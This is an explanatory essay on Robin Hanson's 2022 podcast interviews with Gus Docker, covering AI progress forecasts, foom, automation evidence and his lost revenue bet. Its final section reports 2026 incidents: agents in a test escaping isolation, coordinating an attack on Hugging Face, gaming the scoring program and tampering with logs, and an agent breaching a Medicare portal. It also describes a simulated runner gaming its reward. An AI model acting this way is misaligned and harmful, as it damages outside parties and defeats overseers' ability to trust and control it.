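# Gus Docker's interviews with Robin Hanson on AI and the long-run future

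## The two 2022 interviews and the people in them

In November 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, published two podcast interviews with the economist Robin Hanson. Gus Docker, the podcast's host, conducted both. In the first, Hanson presented a mathematical model of alien civilizations and drew conclusions from it about humanity's future. In the second, he argued that artificial intelligence (AI) would keep improving at roughly its past pace and that most work on making it safe was premature.

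The first interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Grabby Aliens and When Humanity Will Meet Them* (2022), came out on 17 November and runs for an hour. Hanson calls a civilization "grabby" if it spreads through space and visibly changes what it occupies. About half the interview covers Hanson's model of these civilizations. The rest covers whether people will ever leave the solar system, whom they would meet if they did, and whether any of this should affect what anyone does now. Docker announced at the end that Hanson would return to discuss the dangers of AI and why he doubted them.

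That conversation, the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), followed on 24 November and lasts 52 minutes. It begins with Hanson's years in AI research and then turns to when safety work should start. The two men don't get to the history of AI progress, and the signs that would show a break with it, until the second half. Hanson mentions "another podcast" in which he and Docker had discussed whether people plan too much. That discussion is near the start of the aliens interview and uses the same example, billion-dollar projects that run late and over budget. So Docker probably recorded the two interviews in the order they appeared, and a listener who hears only one will miss part of the argument.

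### Docker and Hanson

Docker studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen, according to the Future of Life Institute's staff profile, *Gus Docker*. He is also active in the Danish branch of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Before he took over the institute's show, he made the Utilitarian Podcast, named after the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Docker lists fourteen episodes, from August 2020 to March 2022, and Hanson is not a guest on any of them. The aliens interview opens with "Nice to see you again", apparently said by Hanson, so the two had met before.

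Docker had already discussed many of the same subjects with other guests, though. He interviewed the astrophysicist Milan Cirkovic about aliens in May 2021. In November 2021 he spoke to Magnus Vinding, a writer on the ethics of suffering, and the notes to that episode refer to a reading list of arguments against a sudden AI takeoff. In February 2022 he interviewed the philosopher Neil Sinhababu about world government and, later that month, Bryan Caplan, who teaches economics at Hanson's university, about topics including risks from AI. Docker's questions to Hanson suggest that he knew the sceptical case and was not persuaded by it.

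Hanson is an associate professor at George Mason University in Virginia. On his university page, *Robin D. Hanson*, he lists master's degrees in physics and philosophy from the University of Chicago, nine years as a research programmer, a doctorate in social science from the California Institute of Technology, and a post as research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. Since 1988 he has promoted prediction markets, in which people bet on future events so that the prices serve as forecasts. This interest shows in the AI interview, where he looks to share prices for signs of what is coming and mentions a bet with a colleague.

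Unlike many economists, Hanson also has a history with AI. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he tells Docker that in 1982 or 1983, as a graduate student in Chicago, he was browsing journals in the physics library when he came across articles by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. They described Eurisko, the successor to a program Lenat had built to explore mathematics. Newspapers were predicting that AI would soon transform jobs and the economy, and Hanson, who now calls his younger self "impressionable" and "naive", roughly believed them. In 1984 he received his two master's degrees and moved to Silicon Valley to pursue AI and hypertext publishing, the forerunner of the World Wide Web.

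The boom he joined owed a lot to expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. According to his curriculum vitae, on a George Mason University site, Hanson instead did research in machine learning (the now dominant approach in which programs learn from data) at Lockheed's Artificial Intelligence Center from 1984 to 1989, then worked on statistics at NASA until 1993. He received his doctorate in 1997. Of the two things he had gone west for, the web arrived about ten years later, but the AI revolution described in the newspapers did not. His later scepticism seems to show in the way he tells the story, though one disappointed hope is weak evidence about the next boom, and he does not rest his case on it.

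Hanson had already made this case in September 2019, in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview with Asya Bergal for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He told her that "whatever effort you're putting in, probably now isn't the right time". He argued that people would know more about the problem later, and that any money they spent now would be unavailable then. In its summary, AI Impacts noted that he "famously disagrees" with the theory that AI will arrive very quickly and in one place.

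### The transcripts

Four years on, the Future of Life Institute has not published a transcript of either interview, which makes them slightly harder to quote. Its pages for *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and *Robin Hanson on Grabby Aliens and When Humanity Will Meet Them* both have the words "Coming soon" in place of the transcript. The institute's newer podcast site offers the aliens interview only as audio and video. The chapter list also has an error, giving the last chapter a start time of 53:39 when the one before it starts at 57:48.

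The podcast platform Zencastr has full transcripts, but software generated them and nobody seems to have corrected them. Both men are labelled "Speaker". The context usually makes clear who is talking, though Hanson's answers sometimes run straight into Docker's next question. Lenat appears as "Douglas Leonard" and the image generator DALL-E as "DALI". In the transcript of the Future of Life Institute's aliens interview, the host's name appears as "Gus Dogger", and a passage about filling half the universe has "raviolians" where Hanson must have said "grabby aliens".

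Those errors are harmless, but others are less so. When Hanson asks in the AI interview whether to spend money on safety now or later, the text reads "do you spend the money an hour later". Elsewhere the software has turned his remark that passionate advocates seem to *know* more than their critics into "the advocates no more". The text of the aliens interview gives the age of the universe as "14 million years". The true figure is nearly 14 billion, which Docker gives correctly a few minutes later. Hanson may have misspoken, or the software may have transcribed him wrongly; only the recording can show which. The arguments are clear enough in these texts, but exact wording is worth checking against the audio.

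### Six days before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days after the AI interview came out. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) describes how it soon set records as the fastest-growing technology product in history. The newest examples Hanson and Docker mention are GPT-3, a program from 2020 that generates text, and DALL-E, which generates pictures. These come up only in the last two minutes, when Hanson asks whether such products are finding paying customers. He thought the wave of excitement about AI at the time was already past its peak.

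Hanson's own list of media appearances, George Mason University's *Press/Media on Robin Hanson*, gives an idea of how quickly the setting changed. It has twenty-three entries under the heading "On AI Risk", and Docker's interview is the only one from before ChatGPT. The other twenty-two all date from 2023, most of them from a few weeks that spring, although Hanson had been discussing aliens with podcasters since 2020. The timing of Docker's interview is useful to anyone who wants to judge Hanson as a forecaster, because he committed himself in public at almost the last moment before he could see what was about to happen.

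### A sceptic on a campaigner's podcast

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* (2022), sent six days before the aliens interview, announced the relaunch of the institute's podcast and introduced its latest guest, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the ends people intend) at the funder Open Philanthropy. The same newsletter reported that the institute and nine other organizations had asked the European Parliament to put legal obligations on the makers of general-purpose AI. Four months after the Hanson interviews, the institute went much further, with an open letter calling for a pause on training large AI models (Akhil, 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*).

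Hanson was a dissenting guest on a show whose publisher, the Future of Life Institute, considered the danger serious enough to justify stopping work. In May 2023 he debated the pause with Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders. The podcast still leans toward the institute's view. In a later episode, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why he believes that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction. In the AI interview with Hanson, however, Docker presents his worries as questions that interest him and never cites the Future of Life Institute's positions.

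Docker asked Hanson whether he was "a contrarian among contrarians", since many people in Hanson's circles expected rapid progress in AI. Hanson answered that in such disputes a few passionate advocates will always know the details better than the many sceptics who have other things to do, so the advocates tend to sound more convincing in a debate, whether or not they are right. The warning is fair, but odd coming from Hanson, who is himself one of the few who know the details about AI.

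Hanson had already appeared on the show in the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), published on 28 September 2016. His media list gives Ariel Conn as the episode's author, which fits the institute's *FLI October 2019 Newsletter* (2019), where the staff thanked Conn for hosting the podcast "for the last several years". The episode was about Hanson's book, which describes a future economy run by copies of human minds. Conn recommended the book highly and asked more than once whether anybody would want to live in that world.

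### Four terms

Those copies are *emulations*, or "ems". An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, built from a scan and detailed enough to think and work as that person would. Because an em is software, its owner can copy it and run it faster or slower than a living brain. Conn reports Hanson's estimate that most ems would experience a thousand years in two calendar years. Emulations come up in the AI interview as one of the things that could overtake ordinary progress in software, and in the aliens interview as a candidate for the next great speed-up in economic growth.

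*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI able to do most of the mental work that people do. Docker uses the term more than Hanson does. When Docker asks when AGI will arrive, Hanson instead answers when computers and software will earn as much income as human workers do. A collection of narrow programs could earn that much without any of them being general, so Hanson's answer is not an estimate of when AGI will arrive.

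*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers or users intended. Hanson gives Docker his own, good version of the worry. In it, people pay for AI systems because the systems help them on average, but the systems' behavior drifts further and further from what their owners intended, until the owners lose control. Misalignment can range from a program that cheats at a game to one that seizes power, and much of the argument between the two men is about how much evidence the small cases provide about the large ones.

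*Foom* is slang for a scenario in which one AI system repeatedly improves itself, using each improvement to make the next, and quickly leaves everything else far behind. The word does not occur in the AI interview, but Hanson is referring to this idea when he talks about an innovation much "lumpier" than any so far. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once wrote for Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, as Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality* mentions. Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, paraphrases Yudkowsky's later message as "we're all going to die, it's going to happen very soon". A person can reject foom and still think that misaligned AI is dangerous, or that AI will eventually do nearly all the work.

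### What the two men dispute

Most of Docker and Hanson's disagreements depend on how fast AI will advance. Docker asks about very powerful and perhaps general AI within thirty, fifty or a hundred years. Hanson extends past trends and estimates that it will take several centuries, unless something interrupts those trends.

Having that much time makes it easier to put off preparing for a loss of control. Hanson would wait until engineers have concrete systems and failures to work with. Docker fears that it may be very late by then, and he points out that the world spends little on the problem anyway.

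In the aliens interview, Docker and Hanson mostly discuss whether humanity will spread into space without bringing in AI. Docker expects that once spaceships are cheap enough, some group somewhere will leave. Hanson guesses that a future world government will stop them, because colonists around other stars would be out of its reach and their descendants could turn into anything. He tells Docker that people already dislike the idea of descendants they cannot control, and he mentions AI among the things that frighten them.

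## Will AI progress stay gradual or suddenly speed up?

Hanson bases his case for gradual progress partly on past bursts of excitement about AI and automation. He told Docker that these come roughly every thirty years and bring new investment, a rush of students into the field, and gushing or alarmed newspaper articles. He counts bursts in the 1910s, 1930s, 1960s, 1980s and 90s, and 2010s, and notes that people in the 1820s already feared machines would take every job. Each time, enthusiasts forecast a break with the past that didn't come. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hanson said that after five such failures, the odds that this burst is different are perhaps one in five at most, though he granted that even those odds could be worth attention.

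The cycle is less regular than it sounds. In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, a 2025 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson counts four booms since 1900, ending in 1929, 1973, 2000 and "soon". The first three endings are 44 and 27 years apart. The earliest booms also came before electronic computers, so people then were excited about machinery in general. A few loosely similar cases are a good reason to distrust hype, but a poor basis for estimating a probability.

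Docker objected that earlier forecasters had less data, put in fewer resources and perhaps thought less clearly. Hanson replied that every group of contrarians believes it is the exception, though he agreed that some have better evidence than others. He gave fast AI progress better odds than the one in a thousand he gives to UFOs being alien craft, but couldn't say where the odds fell between that and one in five.

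### Seventy years of small steps

Hanson's argument from the history of computing is stronger. Since the 1950s, engineers have improved hardware at a fairly steady rate. He takes a doubling every two years as typical, though the gain over that time is sometimes closer to 1.5 or 3 times. Algorithms for standard jobs, such as inverting a matrix, have improved about as fast. This is odd because no industry the size of chipmaking works on them.

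His explanation is that cheap hardware makes better software possible. The computation an algorithm needs has a fixed part and a part that grows with the size of the problem, *n*, so the total is roughly *F + a·n^k*. Some good methods have such a large *F* that nobody can try them until computing is cheap enough. Neural networks fit this account well, since researchers had the basic idea decades before they could afford to run large ones.

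Hanson also told Docker that most innovations, in computing as in railroads or nuclear reactors, are small and help with only one kind of task. Recent AI systems have weakened this part of his case. At an OpenAI forum event, a speaker recalled that engineers spent more than two years on a program to beat the world chess champion, and years more on one that could only win at the quiz show Jeopardy. ChatGPT handles a huge range of tasks that nobody specifically built it for. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but anyone can check this by using it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists*, describes the "fear and dread" among mathematicians as AI tools solve open problems, including Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of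 what 35 did when he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers.

### How far there is to go

Hanson estimates how long AI will take to reach a goal by assuming steady progress and comparing how far machines have come in twenty years with how far they still have to go. If the remaining distance is, for example, five times the distance covered, the estimate is 5 × 20 = 100 years. He had earlier used this method to estimate when machines would earn as much as workers, and got several centuries.

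The estimate depends on the ratio, which Hanson got by asking experienced researchers how much progress they had seen in their own fields. By 2012, according to his interview with AI Impacts, their answers had led him to expect a wait of at least a century, and possibly many centuries. He admitted that researchers who are asked for a date tend to say forty or fifty years. He trusts that answer less, because the same people give dates about twice as far off when asked when most people will lose their jobs.

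Even with such an estimate, AI could arrive early, and the chance of that depends on how lumpy progress is. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If AI depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, the chance is one in 200 each year, or about 2.5% over five years. If it instead needs a hundred separate advances, each taking two years on average, the average wait is the same, but the good and bad luck largely cancel out. The total will usually fall within about twenty years of the average, and the chance of finishing in the next five years is almost zero.

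Hanson thinks AI progress is much closer to gradual than sudden. He notes that in every field the few most-cited papers receive a small fraction of all citations, and that the best performance of locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. Even AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, looked to him like an advance of ordinary size for computing.

However, gradual progress is reassuring only if human-level AI is still far off. In 2019, Hanson said he would be very surprised to meet a researcher with broad experience who thought the field was close to it. Such a view is no longer surprising. *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) cites several observers who expect machines to match people at every task within decades, including Dario Amodei, a longtime AI researcher who runs Anthropic.

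### Foom

The case for foom is that an AI system, unlike a locomotive, might be able to improve itself. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length on Overcoming Bias in 2008. Yudkowsky argued that people have built better tools for millennia but have never been able to redesign their own brains, whereas an AI that could rewrite its own software would be able to do the equivalent.

Whether this leads to an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose every gain enables another *r* times as large. If *r* is one half, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so self-improvement only doubles the original gain. If *r* is one or more, the total grows without limit. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear pile, where a tiny adjustment can turn a reaction that dies away into one that sustains itself. He also thought the modest differences between chimpanzee and human brains showed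 how much a small change in design could do.

Hanson reads the literature on human origins differently. He told AI Impacts that several modest improvements to the brain led to language and culture, though evidence of an important difference in architecture could change his mind. His main reply, in the interview with Hanania, was that a corporation is already a superintelligence of sorts. It can do far more than any one person and can improve itself, yet no corporation has taken over the world. People already use code to improve code wherever that is worthwhile, and today's growth is the result. For foom to happen, one project would have to find something far easier than what everyone else is doing and get far ahead before anyone could react. He put the chance of a world-ending fast takeoff at less than 1%.

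That seems a strong argument against a lone program in a basement outrunning everyone else. It is weaker against a whole industry speeding up at once, since no single company then has to pull ahead. Software can also be copied a million times, which Walmart can't do with its best manager.

### Growth modes and the em economy

Hanson does not believe change is always gradual. In the Future of Life Institute interview about aliens, he divides the history of life into growth modes, each far faster than the one before. He expects brain emulations to bring the next growth mode.

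| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 30 million years | |
| Humans | 250,000 years | 120 times |
| Farming | 1,000 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | about 60 times |
| Emulations (hypothetical) | 1 month | 180 times |

Docker asked whether these categories were arbitrary. Hanson answered that growth rates are objective, and that whichever group grows fastest soon dominates, as farmers displaced foragers. He expects ems to make the economy double every month, which would be a jump in growth rate about as large as the earlier ones.

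This history is hard to reconcile with his forecast of several centuries. Farming lasted about ten thousand years, or ten doublings. Industry has lasted a few hundred years, with at most about twenty doublings. If modes last for roughly similar numbers of doublings, the next could begin within the lifetime of people now alive. But Hanson says his forecast holds only if nothing else happens first, and he names ems as one possibility. Ems would take over human jobs, including writing better software, and full automation would then take far less time.

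An em economy could grow so fast because it could copy workers as quickly as factories built computers to run them. The same would be true of any software that could do a person's job, whether or not it began as a brain scan. If ordinary AI can do people's jobs before emulations can, Hanson's reasoning suggests the same jump in growth.

Hanson also allowed for an AI innovation much lumpier than any so far, one so general that it would open a "floodgate" of others. He had heard more about this scenario than any other over the decades, and he told Docker what signs he would expect to see before it happened.

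### Share prices and pay

Hanson said that if investors saw such a change coming, they would bid up the prices of the computers best suited to it and the companies likely to own the software, and wages would rise for the workers those companies needed. Docker thought much of this was already happening in 2022, since Google was very valuable and machine-learning researchers earned a great deal. Hanson replied that even a 5% chance of Google becoming the pivotal company could noticeably raise its share price, and that technology shares had moved less in the previous ten years than in the dot-com boom.

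They have since moved a great deal. Seven technology companies gained $16 trillion in value in three years and came to make up a third of the value of all listed American companies, according to beSpacific's *Understanding the LLM Bubble*. At the dot-com peak in March 2000, the whole technology sector made up about a third of the S&P 500. Pay has jumped too. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* lists among its sources a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. At that rate, capacity grows about elevenfold in two years, compared with the twofold growth Hanson took as normal for hardware, although much of the increase comes from buying more chips rather than better ones.

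The signs Hanson asked for have largely appeared, but a bubble would produce them too. In the dot-com bubble, for example, the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value after March 2000. By 2025 Hanson saw the new stock boom as the latest in his cycle and expected it to end soon, like the others. Share prices are therefore a poor test of his view, since he counted modest prices as evidence against a revolution and now interprets high ones as another bubble.

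Docker's other objection, that markets sometimes fail to foresee a change, looks stronger now than it did then. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reports that people worried about AI safety gave him investment advice such as "buy Nvidia" (the leading maker of AI chips), and that the advice paid off well. One winning trade is weak evidence, but it was a bet on the change that Hanson said the market did not expect.

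### Jobs

Hanson also cited his own study, *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019). Scholl and Hanson collected 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 kinds of American job (which Hanson rounded up to 900 for Docker) were between 1999 and 2019. They examined which features of a job predicted its level of automation, whether those predictors changed over the twenty years, and whether pay or employment changed in jobs that became more automated.

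Pay, employment and other researchers' scores of vulnerability to automation explained about 15% of the variation in automation between jobs. Twenty-five mundane job features from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, explained about 55%. The best predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of work, which is a very old kind of automation. The predictors stayed the same throughout the period studied. The average level of automation did not change significantly, and changes in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment.

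Hanson points out the study's main weakness in Overcoming Bias' *Automation*. The experts' standards may have drifted, so that a job they would have called highly automated in 1999 seemed ordinary by 2019. Automation "may have increased greatly" without showing up in their ratings. The study also has fewer than two reports per job, which is a small sample for tracking change. In May 2025 Hanson added a note to Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* saying that, according to Scholl, five more years of data made little difference. That would extend the data to about 2024, which is still early for seeing ChatGPT's effects. Scholl and Hanson go too far when they conclude that workers have "little to fear" from a future revolution, because twenty years without one can't show how it would affect workers.

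The job figures for 2026 are mixed, and neither they nor a survey of firms looks like evidence of an AI revolution. US unemployment was 4.0% in November, but payrolls fell by 6,000, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Storm, in a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, cites a survey of 6,000 firms in four countries, about 80% of which reported that generative AI had had no measurable effect on employment or productivity over three years.

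White-collar work may be the exception. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer American white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap came from a lack of hiring rather than from layoffs, and the report lists AI only as a possible cause. If AI is a cause, this is the kind of change Scholl and Hanson were looking for, with automation reaching a different set of jobs. Furman also sees difficulty in "certain pockets of the labor market".

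### The billion-dollar bet

Hanson told Docker that the most direct test was whether customers would pay for products like GPT-3. He had bet his colleague Alex Tabarrok that revenue from such products would stay below a billion dollars "in the next 10 years, I guess," but he seems to have misremembered the deadline. *Will Robin Hanson win a bet*, a page on the public forecasting site Metaculus, gives the terms as less than $1 billion in customer revenue from the GPT line of language models before 2025. Hanson said forecasters there put his chances at about 50-50, but they had lowered them to 0.1% by the time the question closed.

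Hanson lost the bet by a wide margin. Manifold Markets' *When will OpenAI's revenue run rate exceed $10B* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who put the company's annual revenue rate at $1 billion in August 2023 and $2 billion in February 2024. Even with no growth after that, OpenAI would have taken in about $2 billion by the deadline. Metaculus still listed the question as unresolved in January 2025, and there seems to be no public record of Hanson paying.

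OpenAI's sales have kept climbing. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that the company took in about $6 billion between August and December 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it reportedly took in $10 billion, ten times the bet's threshold, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion (The Next Web, November 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The losses raise doubts about whether the business will last, but Hanson was asking whether people would pay.

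He had added, correctly, that a billion dollars is "tiny in the world economy". Even $40 billion a year is less than 0.05% of what the world produces. But in 2022 he took weak sales as a sign that nothing big was coming, and that inference was wrong.

### Why the economy lags behind

In his 2025 post, Hanson accepts that millions of people pay for language models, but he expects it to take decades for the effect to show in economic growth or in the share of people working. He expects this because AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam, electricity or the personal computer, and businesses had to reorganize their work and buy complementary equipment before they got much out of any of these. Hanson quotes the business researcher Andrew McAfee, who expects generative AI to be quicker because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in plain language. Hanson answers that making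 money from AI takes much more than that, and that many companies have found it hard. Econofact likewise notes that investment booms in new technology have often done little for productivity in the short to medium term.

Jones reaches a similar conclusion even though he expects AI to keep improving very fast. In his model, tasks depend on one another, so the slowest hold back the rest. If a job consists of ten one-hour tasks and a machine does nine of them instantly, the worker becomes only ten times as productive, however good the machine gets. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws the same lesson from his paper. American income per head has grown about 2% a year for 150 years, but Jones thinks its growth could exceed 5% once AI has automated nearly all of these slow tasks. He joined Anthropic after finishing the paper.

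Jones shows how the economy could change slowly even if AI advances quickly. This is the best defense of Hanson's forecast, but it differs from the argument Hanson gave Docker. In 2022 Hanson expected slow economic change because he expected slow progress in AI.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Foom would show up first inside the AI companies. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code (Decrypt, October 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra computing power and organizational investment.

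A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). He may have meant newer models than the October report covered, or AI may be doing a lot of work that only keeps progress on trend as the problems get harder. The October report deserves more weight than his interview remark because it rests on measurements. The trend may have steepened, though. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025* lists an Epoch AI analysis titled "AI capabilities progress has sped up". A faster trend across the industry counts against Hanson's timetable, but it falls far short of foom.

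The economist Anton Korinek, who now leads research at Anthropic, thinks the pace could change abruptly. In Cole (2026), *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, he warns that fully automating AI research could set off explosive growth within three years. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others have bet $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and a partner that American output per head will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). At those stakes, MacAskill's side needs only a one-in-five chance of winning to break even on average. Sustained 15% growth would double income per head every five years, which is still sixty times slower than Hanson's em economy.

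## Losing control of AI: when to prepare and what would be lost

Docker worried that AI might become very powerful within a century and be misaligned, and he pointed to small examples of misalignment that already existed. If a programmer rewards a simulated runner for covering a long distance, the runner may go round in circles because that is a quick way to score well. Docker thought researchers might extrapolate from such cases to bigger ones. Because the world was spending very little on AI safety, he also saw the research as a cheap hedge, even if Hanson was right that dangerous systems were unlikely to arrive soon.

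In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hanson said that somebody should think about each thing that could go wrong with a technology. But he questioned how much effort to spend on this, and when.

### Cars and coups

Hanson compared losing control of an AI to a car accident, in which a driver loses control of the car, and to a coup, in which citizens lose control of their government. People can do a lot to prevent both. But to make driving safer, they need to know roughly how big and fast cars are, how sharply roads bend and how much the weather matters. To prevent a coup, they need to know what the plotters would have to seize, such as roads or television stations. Somebody in the year 1000 who foresaw cars could have done almost nothing to prevent car accidents.

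Hanson had used the same comparison in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts. When his interviewers suggested building up a field of AI safety researchers in advance, he replied that founding a field of nuclear-war studies in the year 1000 would have been silly. A field takes a certain time to build, and he saw no point in starting until the need was about that far away.

The argument is convincing about the year 1000, but it assumes AI is a long way off. An engineer in 1880 had probably never seen a car either, but could still have learned a lot about brakes from trains. Docker similarly argued that if AI has been advancing fast, today's machine-learning systems may closely resemble the dangerous ones, and researchers already have something concrete to study. Hanson answered that speed is only an indirect sign. He would rather watch for actual losses of control that could do real damage, as in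 a self-driving car but not a "self-toasting toaster".

In *AI Risk, Again*, a blog post from March 2023, Hanson argues that managers already take some of what belongs to owners and customers, because nobody can control them completely, but competition keeps the losses tolerable. He thinks people would still do fine if AI-run businesses took two to four times as much, and if an AI sometimes seized a business outright, provided each business was a small part of the economy. But even if each business were small, thousands of them could run on copies of the same AI model, and they might then all go wrong in the same way at once.

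### Backpacks and banks

Docker's example of the runner did not impress Hanson, who compared AI safety to computer security. Banks, armies and makers of medical instruments put far more effort into security than makers of video games because they have more to lose. Hanson said that his leaving his backpack unlocked is no reason to expect a murderer in his house. He thought it equally unfair to treat a failure in a game as evidence of a problem in banking or the military.

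He is right that people take more care when more is at stake. But the runner's programmers went wrong because they rewarded something other than what they wanted, not because they neglected a safeguard, and a bank that trains an AI by rewarding it can make the same mistake. Unlike an unlocked backpack, which shows only how much its owner worries about thieves, the runner is evidence of how a whole class of AI systems learns.

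### Locks and brakes

Docker then asked whether Hanson's approach was too complacent, since it may already be very late if people wait for AI to misbehave in finance or policing before they invest in safety research. Hanson partly agreed. If nobody had invented locks yet, he said, he might want somebody working on them so that he could put one on his door when he needed it.

He then took most of this back. He asked how an inventor would know to give a car brakes, rather than big bubbles sticking out of the front, before anyone had seen a car. At the start of the industrial revolution, people could have listed general ways to make machines safer, such as an off switch, a regulator or a shield, but he doubted they could have done much more.

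Docker's argument is stronger here. Off switches, regulators and shields turned out to be very useful, and somebody had to invent them. The equivalents for AI would be reliable ways to shut a system down, limit what it can reach and check what it is doing. Nobody can design good brakes without some idea of the vehicle, but researchers can work on all of these with the systems they have. If the work takes ten years, they have to start well before the safeguards are needed.

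In Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, an interview from about 2026, Hanson himself says people should, as soon as possible, set up insurance against losing their jobs to robots. The insurance would pay out whatever kind of robot took the jobs, so people can set it up without knowing what the robots will be like.

### Planning, saving and fear

Docker suspected that Hanson was assuming people are generally better at adapting to problems than preparing for them. Hanson more or less agreed. Besides his usual example of billion-dollar projects, he cited a book in which the physicist Freeman Dyson complained that heavily planned attempts at innovation rarely worked. People who tried to design a huge fusion reactor from scratch spent decades on it and failed. Successful innovators tried something, changed it and tried again.

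But a few researchers who study why simulated runners cheat are already using trial and error, on a scale where the errors are harmless and without a billion-dollar project. At full scale, trial and error works only if people survive their mistakes. One reader made this objection in a comment on *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, a post by Liron Shapira, who had debated Hanson. The reader doubted that nuclear weapons were an example of successfully dealing with dangers as they come, since avoiding disaster had taken so much luck.

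Hanson's best point about money is that people can commit it now and let it grow in a fund until they know what to spend it on. At 5% a year, $1 million becomes about $11 million in fifty years and $130 million in a hundred. But in four years it becomes only $1.2 million, and no amount of money can recover the lost time. Saving is sensible if AI is centuries away, as Hanson's forecast of gradual progress implies, but a poor plan if AI might arrive soon.

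He was more concerned about the non-financial harms. Talk of AI as the biggest issue ever could draw people away from other useful work, reduce enthusiasm and build support for regulation. In *AI Risk, Again* he cites nuclear power as a warning because he believes rules inspired by nightmare scenarios have blocked most of its potential for seventy years. He also told AI Impacts that early alarms might backfire, because the public could learn to dismiss them before the danger was real.

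These are reasonable worries about a movement whose members, including Docker's publisher, were soon calling for a pause, but they are weaker as an objection to Docker's hedge. Hanson told him that the best reassurance would be a promise to spend only a little money and not get in the way of anything else, which is close to what Docker was proposing. Concern about AI has also not deprived the industry of money or talent so far.

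### Hanson's test in 2026

Hanson's test was whether misaligned systems would appear in high-stakes uses. By late 2026 there were at least two possible cases. He does not seem to have commented publicly on either, so the verdict here is inferred from what he told Docker.

The larger case began in July 2026 with a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports these figures, which come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, had three investigators at OpenAI for a total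 of six days. One was Ajeya Cotra, who had been on Docker's podcast shortly before Hanson.

Ryan Greenblatt (2026), another of the investigators, writes in a post of the same title that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get it past the scoring program, and even tried to tamper with logs. METR concluded that most of the attackers were trying to find out how the test was scored. They were doing what Docker's runner did, except that they broke into a real company. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the break-in the first publicly known case of autonomous agents designing and carrying out such an attack.

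In the other case, which came to light later, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. The government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

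Both cases seem to meet Hanson's standard, since health records matter and so does a platform that much of the AI industry relies on. He could reply that the Hugging Face attackers were only taking a test, which is closer to a video game than to a bank. But that reply exposes a gap in his comparison with computer security. An unlocked backpack puts only its contents at risk, while an agent that can leave its task can do damage elsewhere, however low the task's stakes.

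The attack also makes part of *AI Risk, Again* out of date. *AI Risk, Again* described chatbots as "especially unlike" the systems people feared, which were broadly capable agents that improve themselves and hide their intentions. The agents of 2026 made plans together and tried to hide what they had done, though nothing suggests they were improving themselves.

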